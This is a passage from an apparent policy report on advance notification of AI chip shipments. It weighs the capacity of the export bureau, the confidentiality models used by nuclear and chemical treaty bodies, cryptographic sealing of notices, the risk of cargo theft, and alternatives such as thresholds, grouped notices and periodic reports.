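The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the obvious recipient of notices about American chips. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist put its yearly budget at $191 million and reported that the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. They expected the increase to help the bureau modernise its tools. Its enforcement budget had been shrinking in real terms while its duties grew. It had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on staff as of May 2024.

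These figures predate the November 2026 rule, which gives the bureau more licence applications to process. The bureau also receives export declarations separately from the couriered reports on high-performance computers. Someone would have to link both to the notices before software could check them against each other.

Even so, the bureau could afford the matching. Eight people at $100 an hour would cost about $1.5 million a year, less than 1% of its 2025 budget. With a million transfers and poor software, matching would cost $37.5 million, about a fifth of that budget.

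An international body would have different strengths. The IAEA's 900,000 transaction reports come to about 3,600 each working day, so a specialised agency can take in more reports than the chip trade is likely to produce. The IAEA also has inspectors, who carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the agency expected its workload to grow.

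However, the agency depends on national authorities, and some of them are weak. In 2019, the authorities of 20 states with nuclear facilities had limited ability to check information from plant operators before passing it on. The IAEA needed extra effort to get clarification or support from 21 states. A quarter of the states with little or no nuclear material and a simplified safeguards agreement had no responsive contact person. Several states also failed to give the required advance notice of transfers of nuclear material, and 71 did not answer questions in time, according to the agency's report on 2012, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). If states neglect such duties for nuclear material, some would surely neglect them for computer servers, just as some drug authorities leave PEN Online notices unopened.

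Visits are a tighter limit than paperwork. If the screen flagged 2,034 shipments a year, BIS's six officers in Asia would each have to make about 340 visits to inspect them all, more than one every working day. If they made 500 visits in total and chose among the flagged shipments at random, they would reach about nine of the 36 diversions.

More inspectors would not be very expensive at this scale. At an assumed $5,000 per visit, including travel and staff time, 2,034 visits would cost about $10 million a year, or 5% of the bureau's 2025 budget. Premise 3 fairly describes the bureau in 2025, but more staff could change that if most chips travel in large lots. With a million notices and the same screen, the visits would cost about $250 million, more than the bureau's 2025 budget.

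## What a notice reveals about buyers and sellers

To pick out suspicious orders, officials need to know who is buying chips, how many, and where the chips are going. Competitors would pay for the same information. Premise 4, that notices would expose business secrets, is therefore partly true of any notice that is useful to officials. The harm depends on what information the notice must include and, even more, on who can read it.

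### Field by field

| Field | What one notice reveals | What a year of notices reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | That two companies do business | A reseller's whole customer list |
| Delivery site | A data centre its owner may not have announced | How a company divides its computing power between countries |
| Model | Which supplier won the order | How fast buyers are switching to a new design or a rival's chips |
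| Quantity | The size of one delivery | The buyer's total purchases and the seller's total sales |
| Date | When some of the racks will arrive | The pace of construction, including delays |
| Price | The discount on one order | Which customers pay less |

Most single notices would be of little use to a competitor. A notice that 20 racks are going to Microsoft in Virginia would show only that Microsoft is still buying. A notice of a first delivery to a previously unknown site would be more useful.

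A series of notices reveals much more. Suppose a company is filling a data centre with 100,000 chips and receives ten lots of 20 racks each month. After one month, a competitor with the notices could count 14,400 chips. If it also knew the planned size of the site, it could work out that the last racks would arrive about six months later. If an AI laboratory was renting the site, the competitor would also need to know who the tenant was, because the notices would name only the cloud company.

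A chip maker's sales are sensitive because they can move its share price. NVIDIA publishes its results about a month after each quarter ends. With two weeks' notice of every shipment, an official could add up the quarter's deliveries about six weeks before investors saw the results. NVIDIA's market value passed $4 trillion in 2025, and at that value a 1% change in the share price is worth $40 billion. The body receiving the notices would therefore need rules against insider trading as well as espionage.

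Price is the easiest field to leave out. If notices included it, anyone who saw that one buyer paid $60 million for 20 racks and another paid $57 million for the same order would know that the second buyer got a 5% discount. Neither treaty requires a notice to state the price, and officials looking for diversion can estimate an order's value from the model and quantity.

### What outsiders already know

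Some of this information is public. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though the company need not name the customer. Taiwan's listed companies publish their revenue every month, so investors can follow the sales of TSMC and the main server assemblers with a delay of about ten days. Buyers also announce large deals. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips.

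Data companies sell some countries' customs records, which include names, models and prices. Bloomberg used such records in October 2024 to report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia more than 1,000 Dell servers built for advanced AI chips, worth about $300 million. In the United States, data from ocean cargo manifests can become public, although a shipper may ask customs to keep its name and address confidential, according to regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. But AI servers seem to travel mostly by air from Taiwan and by truck from Mexico, so most of them probably don't appear in ocean records.

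Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from building permits and from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. A 72-chip rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a site with 180 megawatts for its computers could run about 1,400 racks, or 100,000 chips.

These estimates often come months before the chips do, but they can't establish which model is inside or whether the racks have arrived. A notice would supply both facts. A complete set of notices would also replace Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for chip sales with a count.

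Notices would give officials the most new information about small buyers. Many owners of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace don't publish financial accounts, and a building with 20 racks looks like any other warehouse from above. Officials most need to know about these companies, which would also lose the most privacy.

### Why governments may object

A country's chip notices could be added up to measure its computing power. A rival government could use them to see how far behind the country was, which supplier it depended on and which sites to spy on or sabotage. The notices would also show purchases by a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. If the agency bought through a contractor, a large delivery to an otherwise minor company might still reveal the purchase.

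Governments sometimes insist on secrecy even about weapons that have already been destroyed. The OPCW's report on 2024 lists eight countries that had declared chemical weapons but calls one of them only "a State Party", because that country asked the organisation to treat its name as highly protected information. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments allow, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material, but it need not reveal classified details of the activity.

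A chip treaty could let each government report the total computing power of its military chips without listing the sites. That would protect real secrets, but a government could avoid inspection of any data centre by calling it military.

### How the treaty bodies protect information

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. Employees may see confidential material only if their work requires it, and as far as possible they must store it in a form that does not directly identify the facility. The director-general must punish employees who break the rules and may waive their legal immunity in serious cases. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost business because of a leak could not claim damages from it.

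A policy, which member states last revised in 2017, divides confidential information into three classes: restricted, protected and highly protected. The class depends on how much damage a leak could do to a country, a company or the treaty. The OPCW (2017) gives "a detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them" as an example of highly protected information.

A year of chip notices would be a customer list. Inspectors normally see such lists only during a visit, and the company can usually keep them on its own premises. A notice system would instead collect the same information from the whole industry in one place.

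Even information in the highest class goes to other governments if the treaty entitles them to it. The Secretariat routinely gives member states one another's annual declarations of Schedule 1 transfers. The annex does not list the 30-day notices for routine sharing, but the annual declarations repeat much of what the notices contain. Governments accept this for 29 small transfers a year. Under the same rule for chips, China and the United States could each read a list of the other's sales a few months after the end of each year.

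The nuclear model agreement is stricter. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except for specific information that its Board of Governors or its own staff need. It may publish summaries only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. These rules are a better model for chips, though 35 countries sit on the Board and some are rivals.

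According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency keeps the most sensitive of this information on a network with no connection to the internet, but states can send their reports through a secure web portal, which 127 had joined by June 2025. Chip notices would also have to arrive over the internet, and officials would have to search them within days. An isolated network would therefore protect old notices better than new ones, which are the most useful to a thief.

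### American secrecy laws

U.S. regulations already exempt a similar filing, the export declaration, from public disclosure unless the commerce secretary decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest (eCFR). Other federal agencies use the declarations to find illegal exports (Federal Register, 2014).

Licence applications have had similar protection for decades. The D.C. Circuit's 2003 ruling in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* quotes an older export law that withheld applications from the public unless the secretary found that release was in the national interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a similar rule.

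In another case under the older law, which Justia reproduces, the Commerce Department refused even to name licence holders, arguing that the names, together with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The same argument applies to chip notices, since a competitor could combine a buyer's name with satellite photographs and company accounts.

These laws keep companies' information from the public but not from the rest of the government. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the Commerce Department could give this information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

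Sharing notices with an international body would need a further provision. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. It exempts company data from freedom-of-information requests but lets officials send the data to the OPCW's Secretariat, according to CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality of information*. The government must normally give notice before publishing the data in the national interest.

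The government can also use the data to enforce other laws, as OpenJurist's *Confidentiality of information* explains. Under the same terms, a chip company's notices might be used in a tax or antitrust case, which would give the company a reason to write as little as possible on the form.

### Leaks and break-ins

Both treaty bodies have been targets of espionage. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after finding Wi-Fi hacking equipment in their car, parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. Russia denied that they were spying. In 2024, the OPCW tracked a high volume of cyberattacks, some sophisticated and aimed at particular employees.

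Member states also mishandle confidential information. The OPCW counted 10 such incidents in 2024, down from 25 a year earlier. Security in The Hague cannot prevent these errors, and a chip system that sent notices to dozens of governments would have the same problem.

In May 2025, the IAEA told its member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Iran called the accusation slanderous.

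Iran has made its own complaints about confidentiality. On 2 December 2020, it wrote to the IAEA about plans to install more centrifuges, and the agency reported this to its members. Reuters published details of the report two days after the date of the letter, according to the Financial Tribune's *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*. Press TV (2020), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that Iran's envoy complained that the report had reached the media before Board members could find it. An ordinary chip notice would be less newsworthy, and under the nuclear rule it would rarely go to the Board. But officials would probably share suspicious ones, which could leak just as quickly.

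Iranian sources have also alleged that the IAEA secretly passed Iran's confidential messages to Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The allegation is weak evidence of a leak because it comes from one side of a conflict, but it shows why a government might hesitate to file notices with a body it suspects of helping an enemy.

National authorities are no safer. In 2006, an attack through Chinese servers forced the Bureau of Industry and Security to replace hundreds of computers. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China broke into the commerce secretary's email account. China denied involvement.

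None of these incidents is publicly known to have exposed an advance notice. But the chemical notices cover such a small trade that few spies would want them, so their apparent safety is weak evidence that a file of chip buyers would be secure.

### Sealing a notice until an inspection

A cryptographic method called a commitment lets a sender file a notice that nobody else can read until the sender opens it. Suppose a seller plans to send 1,440 chips to a data centre in Malaysia on 14 May.

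1. The seller writes down the buyer, site, model, quantity and date, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the whole record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the record changes the code completely, and there is no practical way to calculate the record from the code.
3. On 30 April, the seller files only the code. The receiving body learns that this seller has filed something, but not who the buyer is.
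4. In June, an inspector visits the data centre and asks the seller to open the notice. The seller hands over the record and the random number.
5. The inspector repeats the calculation. If the result is the code from 30 April, the seller has not changed the record since then.

The random number is essential because the other facts are easy to guess. With 2,000 possible buyers, 10 models, 100 likely quantities and 30 dates, there are only 60 million possible records. A gaming processor can calculate billions of these codes per second, so a competitor could try every record in less than a second. A 256-bit random number gives each record about 10⁷⁷ possible versions, far too many to try. The seller must keep the number safe, and the law would have to treat a lost number like a missing notice, because otherwise a smuggler could pretend to have lost it.

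A commitment proves that the seller has not changed the information in a notice since sealing it, but that information may have been false from the start. In the Singapore case, the suppliers would have sealed Aperia's name as the end user and later opened the notice in good faith.

The larger problem is that officials cannot act on a notice while it is sealed. The screen in the earlier example caught 36 of 40 diversions by flagging 2,034 shipments. If officials instead opened 2,034 sealed notices at random, they would expect to find about two diversions. They also could not spot a buyer like the Malaysian shell company before the chips left.

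Sealed notices are also hard to match. The buyer can file the same code as the seller if the seller shares the record and the random number. But if the buyer corrects the date by one day, the two codes will be entirely different, and officials cannot tell a small correction from a missing shipment.

A partly sealed notice would avoid some of these problems. The seller could leave the buyer's name, the country and a rough quantity in plain text, and seal the address, the exact quantity and the date. Officials could still notice an unfamiliar buyer and ask the seller to unseal the rest. Sealing the address and date would also hide them from thieves. But the notice would still expose the buyer's name, which is often a reseller's most valuable secret.

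### Totals and shared keys

A seller could also disclose only its total sales to a country. Another kind of commitment lets officials check the total without seeing the individual orders. To seal a quantity *m*, the seller picks a random number *r* and files

C = gᵐ × hʳ

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. The system is secure only if nobody knows which power of *g* equals *h*.

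If the seller files three such commitments for 1,440, 720 and 2,880 chips, officials can multiply the commitments. Multiplying adds the exponents, so the product is a commitment to 5,040 chips. At the end of the quarter, the seller reveals this total and the sum of its three random numbers. Officials can then confirm that the total matches the three commitments without learning the size of any one order.

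Totals can still reveal confidential purchases. If a country has only two buyers, each can subtract its own purchases from the total and learn what the other bought. Statistical offices often withhold totals that cover very few companies, but for chips that could mean withholding the figures for many countries. Officials also can't tell from a total which shipment to stop.

Another option is to encrypt the full notice and divide the key. The seller's government, the buyer's government and an international secretariat could each hold one part, and any two parts would open the notice. No single employee or hacked computer could then expose it. But two holders could collude, and getting two bodies to agree might use up much of a two-week warning. Requiring all three parts would be worse, since a government helping smugglers could refuse to open the notice.

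Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists privacy-preserving verification among the tools that do not yet meet the standard governments would need. But his paper is about checking what chips are used for, which is much harder than sealing a shipping record. Programmers have used hash functions and split keys for decades, so the obstacles to sealed notices are mostly legal and practical.

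### One's own government or a rival's

An American exporter with a licence still has to worry about leaks, but a notice would give the Commerce Department little information that isn't already in its files, so Premise 4 is weak against this kind of notice.

If a seller in Taiwan had to notify Washington of a sale to Japan, American officials would learn about purchases by Japanese companies that compete with American ones. A narrower arrangement, modeled on the drug precursor system, would have the exporting country notify the importing country. Malaysia's government would then learn about deliveries to Malaysia without China's government being told. An international body would still have to run the system, as the International Narcotics Control Board does for precursors, and it could see the notices too.

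Export controls can work without giving rivals any information, but a treaty that limited both American and Chinese computing power could not, because each side would want proof of what the other was buying. Premise 4 is strongest for such a treaty, particularly if member states could read the notices as they can read chemical declarations. Under the nuclear rule, only the body's staff would see the notices, though each government would still have to trust employees from rival countries.

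The two countries could instead keep readable notices at home and file sealed copies with the international body. Its inspectors could later open a sample of these copies and compare them with the chips in a data centre. That would protect most business secrets, but only the national authority could act before a shipment left. If that authority wanted the chips to go through, the advance warning would not help the other side.

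## Whether notices put shipments at risk of theft

A thief needs only one notice, if it gives the place and day of a delivery, while a competitor needs months of notices to learn much about a company. Whether notices would help thieves, as Premise 5 claims, depends mainly on who can read them before the goods arrive.

### Published schedules and confidential notices

If a government published a schedule of upcoming chip deliveries, premise 5 would plainly be true. If the notice were confidential, a thief would have to bribe an official or break into a computer to learn the schedule. A record released after delivery would come too late to help anyone rob the truck, though it might tell a burglar which building holds the chips.

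None of the systems described so far publishes a schedule in advance. The OPCW reports the number of Schedule 1 transfers long after they happen, and the public cannot see the notices sent to the IAEA, PEN Online or the American export system. Copying the treaty rule would not create a public calendar, so premise 5 depends on leaks. Leaks are a real possibility, given the break-ins at the treaty bodies and the Commerce Department.

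### What the nuclear theft figures show

The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that states voluntarily report as missing or found where it should not be. The database recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. That is about 400 transport thefts overall, or 12 a year. In roughly 240 of them, the material is still missing.

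These figures show that goods are vulnerable on the road, but not how thieves knew about them. They do not separate shipments announced to an authority from unannounced ones. The rising share for transport could also reflect fewer thefts from buildings.

Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources for industrial or medical equipment, which the IAEA's advance notice rule does not cover. Thieves may want the equipment for its resale or scrap value, and someone who steals a van may not know there is a radioactive gauge inside. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the agency has confirmed a link to trafficking in about 4% of thefts and considers most trafficking opportunistic.

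The IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of radioactive material travel each year, so reported transport thefts amount to about one in 1.6 million shipments. The true rate is surely higher, because states do not report every theft. A fair test of premise 5 would compare thefts of announced shipments with thefts of similar unannounced ones. This would be difficult because announced shipments are usually better guarded.

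### How the American nuclear regulator keeps schedules secret

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies to tell many officials about a shipment of spent reactor fuel while keeping the date from everyone else. Under part 73 of its regulations, the shipper must notify the commission at least ten days before the fuel leaves. It must also write to the governor of each state on the route, or an official the governor has chosen, about a week or more ahead. Native American tribes that take part in the programme receive notice of fuel that will cross their reservations.

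The shipper puts the estimated dates and times on a separate sheet, so an official can lock up the schedule and still circulate the rest of the notice. The schedule counts as Safeguards Information, a legal category for security details that are sensitive but not classified. Only people who need it for their work may see it, and they must lock it away when they are not using it. These rules apply to state officials as well as the company, generally until ten days after the shipment or, for a series of related shipments, ten days after the last one.

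Part 71 of the regulations requires less precise dates for some other nuclear waste. The shipper gives the seven-day periods in which it expects the waste to leave, reach each state border, and arrive at its destination. If the schedule slips, the shipper must telephone the officials it has notified.

The NRC's rules are a useful model for a chip notice, but they do not prove that secrecy prevents theft. Spent fuel travels in very heavy casks under armed guard, and a thief would struggle to find a buyer. AI servers are much easier to steal and sell.

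### Thefts of AI hardware

Thieves already steal AI hardware without the help of a general notice rule. On 29 August 2026, a truck collected six pallets of NVIDIA hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. In *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, Brink (2026) reports that the truck had a food transport company's logo on it and that investigators lost its trail in Southern California. The load was reportedly worth $11.4 million, or about $1.9 million per pallet. Police have confirmed that they are investigating a grand theft, but not the load's value, its exact contents or whether the driver was an impostor.

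In December 2024, thieves stole NVIDIA chips worth more than $7 million from a California warehouse the day before the chips were due at a Super Micro building (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). The timing suggests that somebody knew the delivery date, though it could be a coincidence. The trucking industry's trade association, ATA (2025), counts warehouse thefts as cargo theft if the goods are on their way to a customer.

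*Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes another load, stolen in Nevada, that contained about $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products. Reno police announced the theft in July 2025, and authorities found the empty trailer in California two weeks later.

Thieves also take the equipment that connects AI chips. In April 2026, thieves allegedly stole 34,560 optical cables and 96 switch modules on the way from Mississippi to Texas, according to TechSpot. In June, the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, worth $550,000. A sergeant said the thieves had used falsified carrier documents. TechSpot also cites a *Wired* report of two California trucks that vanished despite private escorts. *Wired* could not verify either case, but three freight security specialists suspect that the drivers were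 involved.

Some thieves have much worse information. In September 2026, a gang stole two trailers, one with NVIDIA branding, from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in California. The trailers held 40,000 pounds of sand, which PlusAI uses to imitate freight in road tests. Police believe the thieves expected NVIDIA technology, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). The thieves evidently relied on the logo. A leaked notice would have been very useful to them, which counts in favour of premise 5.

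### How large the losses are

The best American statistics come from CargoNet, a service of the data company Verisk that records thefts in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) counts 3,594 incidents that year, almost the same number as in 2024, but losses rose by 60%. Thefts of televisions and personal computers fell, while organised groups took more interest in components for business computing. Electronics of all kinds made up 22% of cargo thefts in 2025, according to Overhaul, a cargo security firm that Rogelberg cites.

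Cargo thefts have become fewer and larger in 2026. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) reports 677 incidents in the second quarter, 26% fewer than a year earlier. Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026) puts third-quarter losses at $230.1 million. Over the first nine months, the number of thefts fell by 25%, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). The average loss rose by about 72% to $448,456, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). These figures cover all goods that travel by truck, including copper and food, and a few very large thefts can raise the average substantially.

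Rogelberg reports that Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment alone since it began keeping track. The number of these thefts has risen 34% since 2024, and their value has more than doubled. Overhaul sells theft protection, so it has an interest in high figures, but it may also miss thefts that victims don't disclose.

Even if all $150 million had disappeared in a single year, it would be less than 0.04% of the roughly $417 billion of hardware in the earlier estimate. The true share could be higher, because that estimate is global and Overhaul's count may not be.

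Stolen chips are also a small part of the smuggling problem. Olaf Groth, a Berkeley professor, told ABC News that they sell abroad for about twice the American price, so thieves have a reason to export them. If the $150 million in thefts had been entirely chips, at $50,000 each, that would be 3,000 chips. Rogelberg cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Even if all 3,000 stolen chips had gone abroad, they would account for about 1% of the low figure. Smugglers get far more chips by buying them through front companies.

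### Where thieves get their information

Much of the information that thieves use comes from the freight business. Highway, a company that checks the identity of truckers, found that compromised communications, such as a trucking company's hacked email account, played a part in 40.2% of stolen loads in the third quarter of 2026, up from 34.4% in the second (IT Business Net, *Highway’s Q3 2026 Freight Fraud Index Highlights Compromised Communications*, 2026). The total number of stolen loads it recorded fell by 28.1%, so the share rose mostly because other kinds of theft fell.

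Verisk says a hacked account can show criminals which shipments are valuable. It also says computing equipment worth millions often travels as ordinary freight, with standard security. David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, told Rogelberg that criminal groups have people among drivers and warehouse operators.

None of these accounts traces a theft to a government filing. This is only modest evidence that filings are safe, because no government yet keeps a general record of upcoming chip deliveries, and police rarely say how thieves learned about a shipment.

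### How much risk a notice would add

If 50 people at the seller, the buyer, the freight companies and the warehouses know when a consignment will arrive, five officials reading the notice would raise that number by a tenth. If officials leak as often as freight workers, and every theft begins with a leak, thefts would also rise by a tenth. On losses of $150 million a year, that would add $15 million, which is almost four times the $4 million estimate for paperwork but less than 0.004% of the value of the hardware.

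The numbers of people are guesses, and the calculation treats all leaks as equally harmful. A driver knows about one load and a trucking company knows about its own customers, but a thief with a national file could choose from every coming delivery. Keith Lewis of CargoNet said in Verisk's report that the groups behind the largest losses "are trying to identify the right shipment". A consignment of 20 racks is worth about $60 million, more than five times the reported value of the Oakland load, and one such theft a year would quadruple the $15 million estimate. However, a full rack weighs more than a tonne, so thieves would probably prefer smaller machines that are easier to move and sell.

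Premise 5 is therefore true in a weak sense, because any extra copy of a schedule adds some risk. The added losses would probably be small compared with the value of the trade, but one careless authority could make them much larger.

Notices might also help the victims of theft. If they listed serial numbers, police who found a pallet of servers could look up the owner. They would help less in detecting thefts, because a buyer expecting $11 million of hardware will usually realize that it hasn't arrived.

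### Protecting the schedule

The easiest way to protect shipments is to leave out of the notice anything officials do not need, such as the driver's name, the route and the pickup time. American export declarations already name the carrier, so a chip notice could omit it and leave that information in the customs system, where fewer people would see it.

Notices could also reduce the risk of theft by giving a range of dates, such as the NRC's seven-day periods, instead of the exact day of delivery. But an inspector who arrived at the end of the week might find that the buyer had already sent the servers on. A 30-day range would hide the delivery better but leave even more time to move the chips. Officials could ask for the exact day only when they planned a visit. With 500 visits a year and 40,000 notices, they would hold exact dates for about one notice in 80. However, a seller who received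 such a request would know to expect an inspection and might warn the buyer.

Deleting notices soon after delivery would do little against theft in transit, because thieves want to know about upcoming shipments. It would protect buyers from burglars and spies, but it would greatly hinder investigators. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department's inspection came at least six months after many of the servers had allegedly gone to China. If the department had deleted its notices after 30 days, it would have had none to compare with the machines on display. Moving old notices to an isolated network like the IAEA's would be better than deleting them.

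A government that wants to publish some of the information can delay publication, as the NRC does. If the delay covered a whole series of deliveries, the first delivery date at the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would stay secret for more than seven months. Journalists and researchers, who have uncovered some of the known smuggling, would then get the information too late to help stop a shipment. Even after a delay, published addresses would guide burglars to the smaller sites, so it would be safer to publish only yearly totals for each country.

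Limiting who can see the notices would reduce the danger of keeping them all in one large file. If notices went only to the importing country, as in the drug precursor system, a thief who bribed an official in Malaysia would learn nothing about deliveries elsewhere. But that official would be less likely to spot a smuggler who had split a large order among Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

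## Thresholds, grouped notices and periodic reports

According to Premise 6, simpler rules would give most of the benefit of advance notice without requiring a notice for every shipment. Such rules can exempt small shipments, cover many shipments with one notice, or let companies report after the goods have gone. Smugglers who split a large order can also get around many of these rules.

| Form of reporting | What the sender files | Existing example |
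|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A notice only above a set quantity | One effective kilogram of nuclear material |
| Successive-shipment rule | A notice once smaller shipments add up to the threshold | The three-month total in the nuclear rule |
| Grouped notice | One notice for a series of shipments | General notifications for hazardous waste |
| Periodic list | Every transfer, reported after the fact | Quarterly reports on exports of nuclear equipment |
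| Periodic total | One sum for each product and trading partner | Yearly declarations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals |

### What a threshold saves and what it hides

In an earlier example, 9 million chips travelled in lots of ten racks and another million in pairs of eight-chip servers, which made 75,000 consignments on one leg. A threshold of 100 chips would exempt every 16-chip pair of servers. Companies would file only 12,500 notices, a sixth of the total, but these would still cover nine-tenths of the chips.

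The threshold would exempt a million chips, about seven times the 140,000 that Grunewald and Fist give as their median estimate of the number smuggled to China in 2024. All of that smuggling could therefore fall below the threshold.

Adding up a buyer's successive shipments would put some of these sales over the threshold. A buyer who took two eight-chip servers a week would pass 100 chips in the seventh week. But somebody has to keep the running total, and each seller knows only its own sales. The nuclear rule avoids this problem because a national authority already keeps accounts of all nuclear material in the country.

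### One notice for many deliveries

The Basel Convention, the treaty on international shipments of hazardous waste, lets an exporter cover regular shipments with one general notification if the waste has the same characteristics and goes to the same disposal site through the same customs offices. The notification lasts up to 12 months. This is stricter than advance notice because the countries involved must consent. A document also travels with each load, and the European Union requires a short message a few days before each load leaves.

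Chip sellers could use the same two steps. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would receive 70 deliveries over about seven months. Instead of 70 full notices, the seller could file one giving the buyer, site, chip model, period and maximum quantity. Officials would check the buyer before the first delivery. The seller would then send the serial numbers in a brief message at each dispatch, and software would subtract those chips from the maximum.

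If each of the 2,000 buyers assumed earlier had one seller, and that seller renewed its notice every quarter, the 75,000 consignments would need 8,000 full notices. There would still be 75,000 short messages, but officials would not have to read them.

Experience with Notified Advanced Computing, the licence exception that required 25 days' notice, also supports grouping notices. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes its shipment-by-shipment process as cumbersome for both the Commerce Department and industry, and proposes a single approval for all chips of the same design. That approval would apply to products rather than buyers, but like grouped notices, it would save officials from reviewing the same facts repeatedly.

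The main risk is that officials stop paying attention after the first check. A front company could accept several deliveries honestly and divert the rest. A rule could require a new review whenever the buyer changed the site, raised the maximum or took deliveries faster than it could plausibly install them.

Grouped notices keep nearly all the warning time and remove most of the reading. They support premise 6 as an objection to filing a full notice for every shipment but not to early warning, because a grouped notice still arrives before the goods leave.

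### Lists filed after the fact

Many states have an Additional Protocol, a supplement to their safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It requires them to report exports of nuclear equipment, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium, and of certain materials, such as heavy water. For each export, the state reports the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the agency might not learn of an export made on 1 January until the end of May. The importing state has to confirm the details only if the agency asks.

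Such a list arrives later than a notice but can be just as detailed. The delay matters mainly for chips that leave the buyer before an inspector can visit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to combine periodic reports with advance notice in the AI Diffusion Rule. Data-centre companies with a special approval would have had to account for the chips at each facility every February and August, including any they had lost, broken, moved or resold. Companies with the broadest approval would also have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

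### Yearly totals and the chemical discrepancies

The strongest evidence about reporting totals comes from the less restricted chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, which have large commercial markets. In 2023, 124 states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Each state declares how much of each chemical it exported to and imported from each other country that year. The OPCW then compares the exporter's figures with the importer's.

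The exporting and importing states' figures usually don't match. For 2023, the OPCW counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. Because states declare totals, each "transfer" is apparently a year's trade in one chemical between two countries. The quantity exceeded the declaration threshold in 807 transfers, and 567 of those (70%) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 states.

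The rate is high even though the test is lenient. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), two declared figures count as a discrepancy only if they differ by more than the threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. It also counts as a discrepancy when one state declares a quantity above the threshold and the other declares nothing. The rate for 2019 was 71%, so it barely changed in four years.

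Most of the causes listed in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* are innocent:

- **Punctuation.** "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.
- **The calendar.** If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two states declare it in different years, which can produce a discrepancy in both.
- **Mixtures.** One state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number. The other declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The same goods then produce three discrepancies.
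- **Different national rules.** One state counts mixtures with more than 10% of a chemical, and the other counts only those with more than 30%. The first declares 25.8 tonnes and the second declares 21.
- **Small traders.** An exporting state asks companies to report only if they individually ship a tonne or more. It declares 1.2 tonnes, while the importing state declares 2.6, because the exporter's figure leaves out the companies below the limit.

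The last example is the same gap that a smuggler could exploit by splitting orders, except that here nobody is cheating.

Corrections can leave part of a difference unexplained. In another of the OPCW's examples, one state declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner declares imports of 20 tonnes. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, recorded under the wrong name. It corrects its figure to 35 tonnes, which is still 15 more than the importer's. That difference is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the case no longer counts as a discrepancy.

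Chip totals would avoid some of these errors because chips come in whole units and aren't diluted. But more frequent reports would make the calendar problem worse. If deliveries take five days, about 1.4% of a year's shipments are in transit when the year ends, compared with about 5.5% of a quarter's shipments when the quarter ends. Both sides could avoid this by using the dispatch date.

Annual totals are also reported late. A state has until about the end of March to declare the previous year's trade, and a quarter of the states that filed in 2024 missed the deadline. A chemical exported in January 2023 could go undeclared for more than 14 months.

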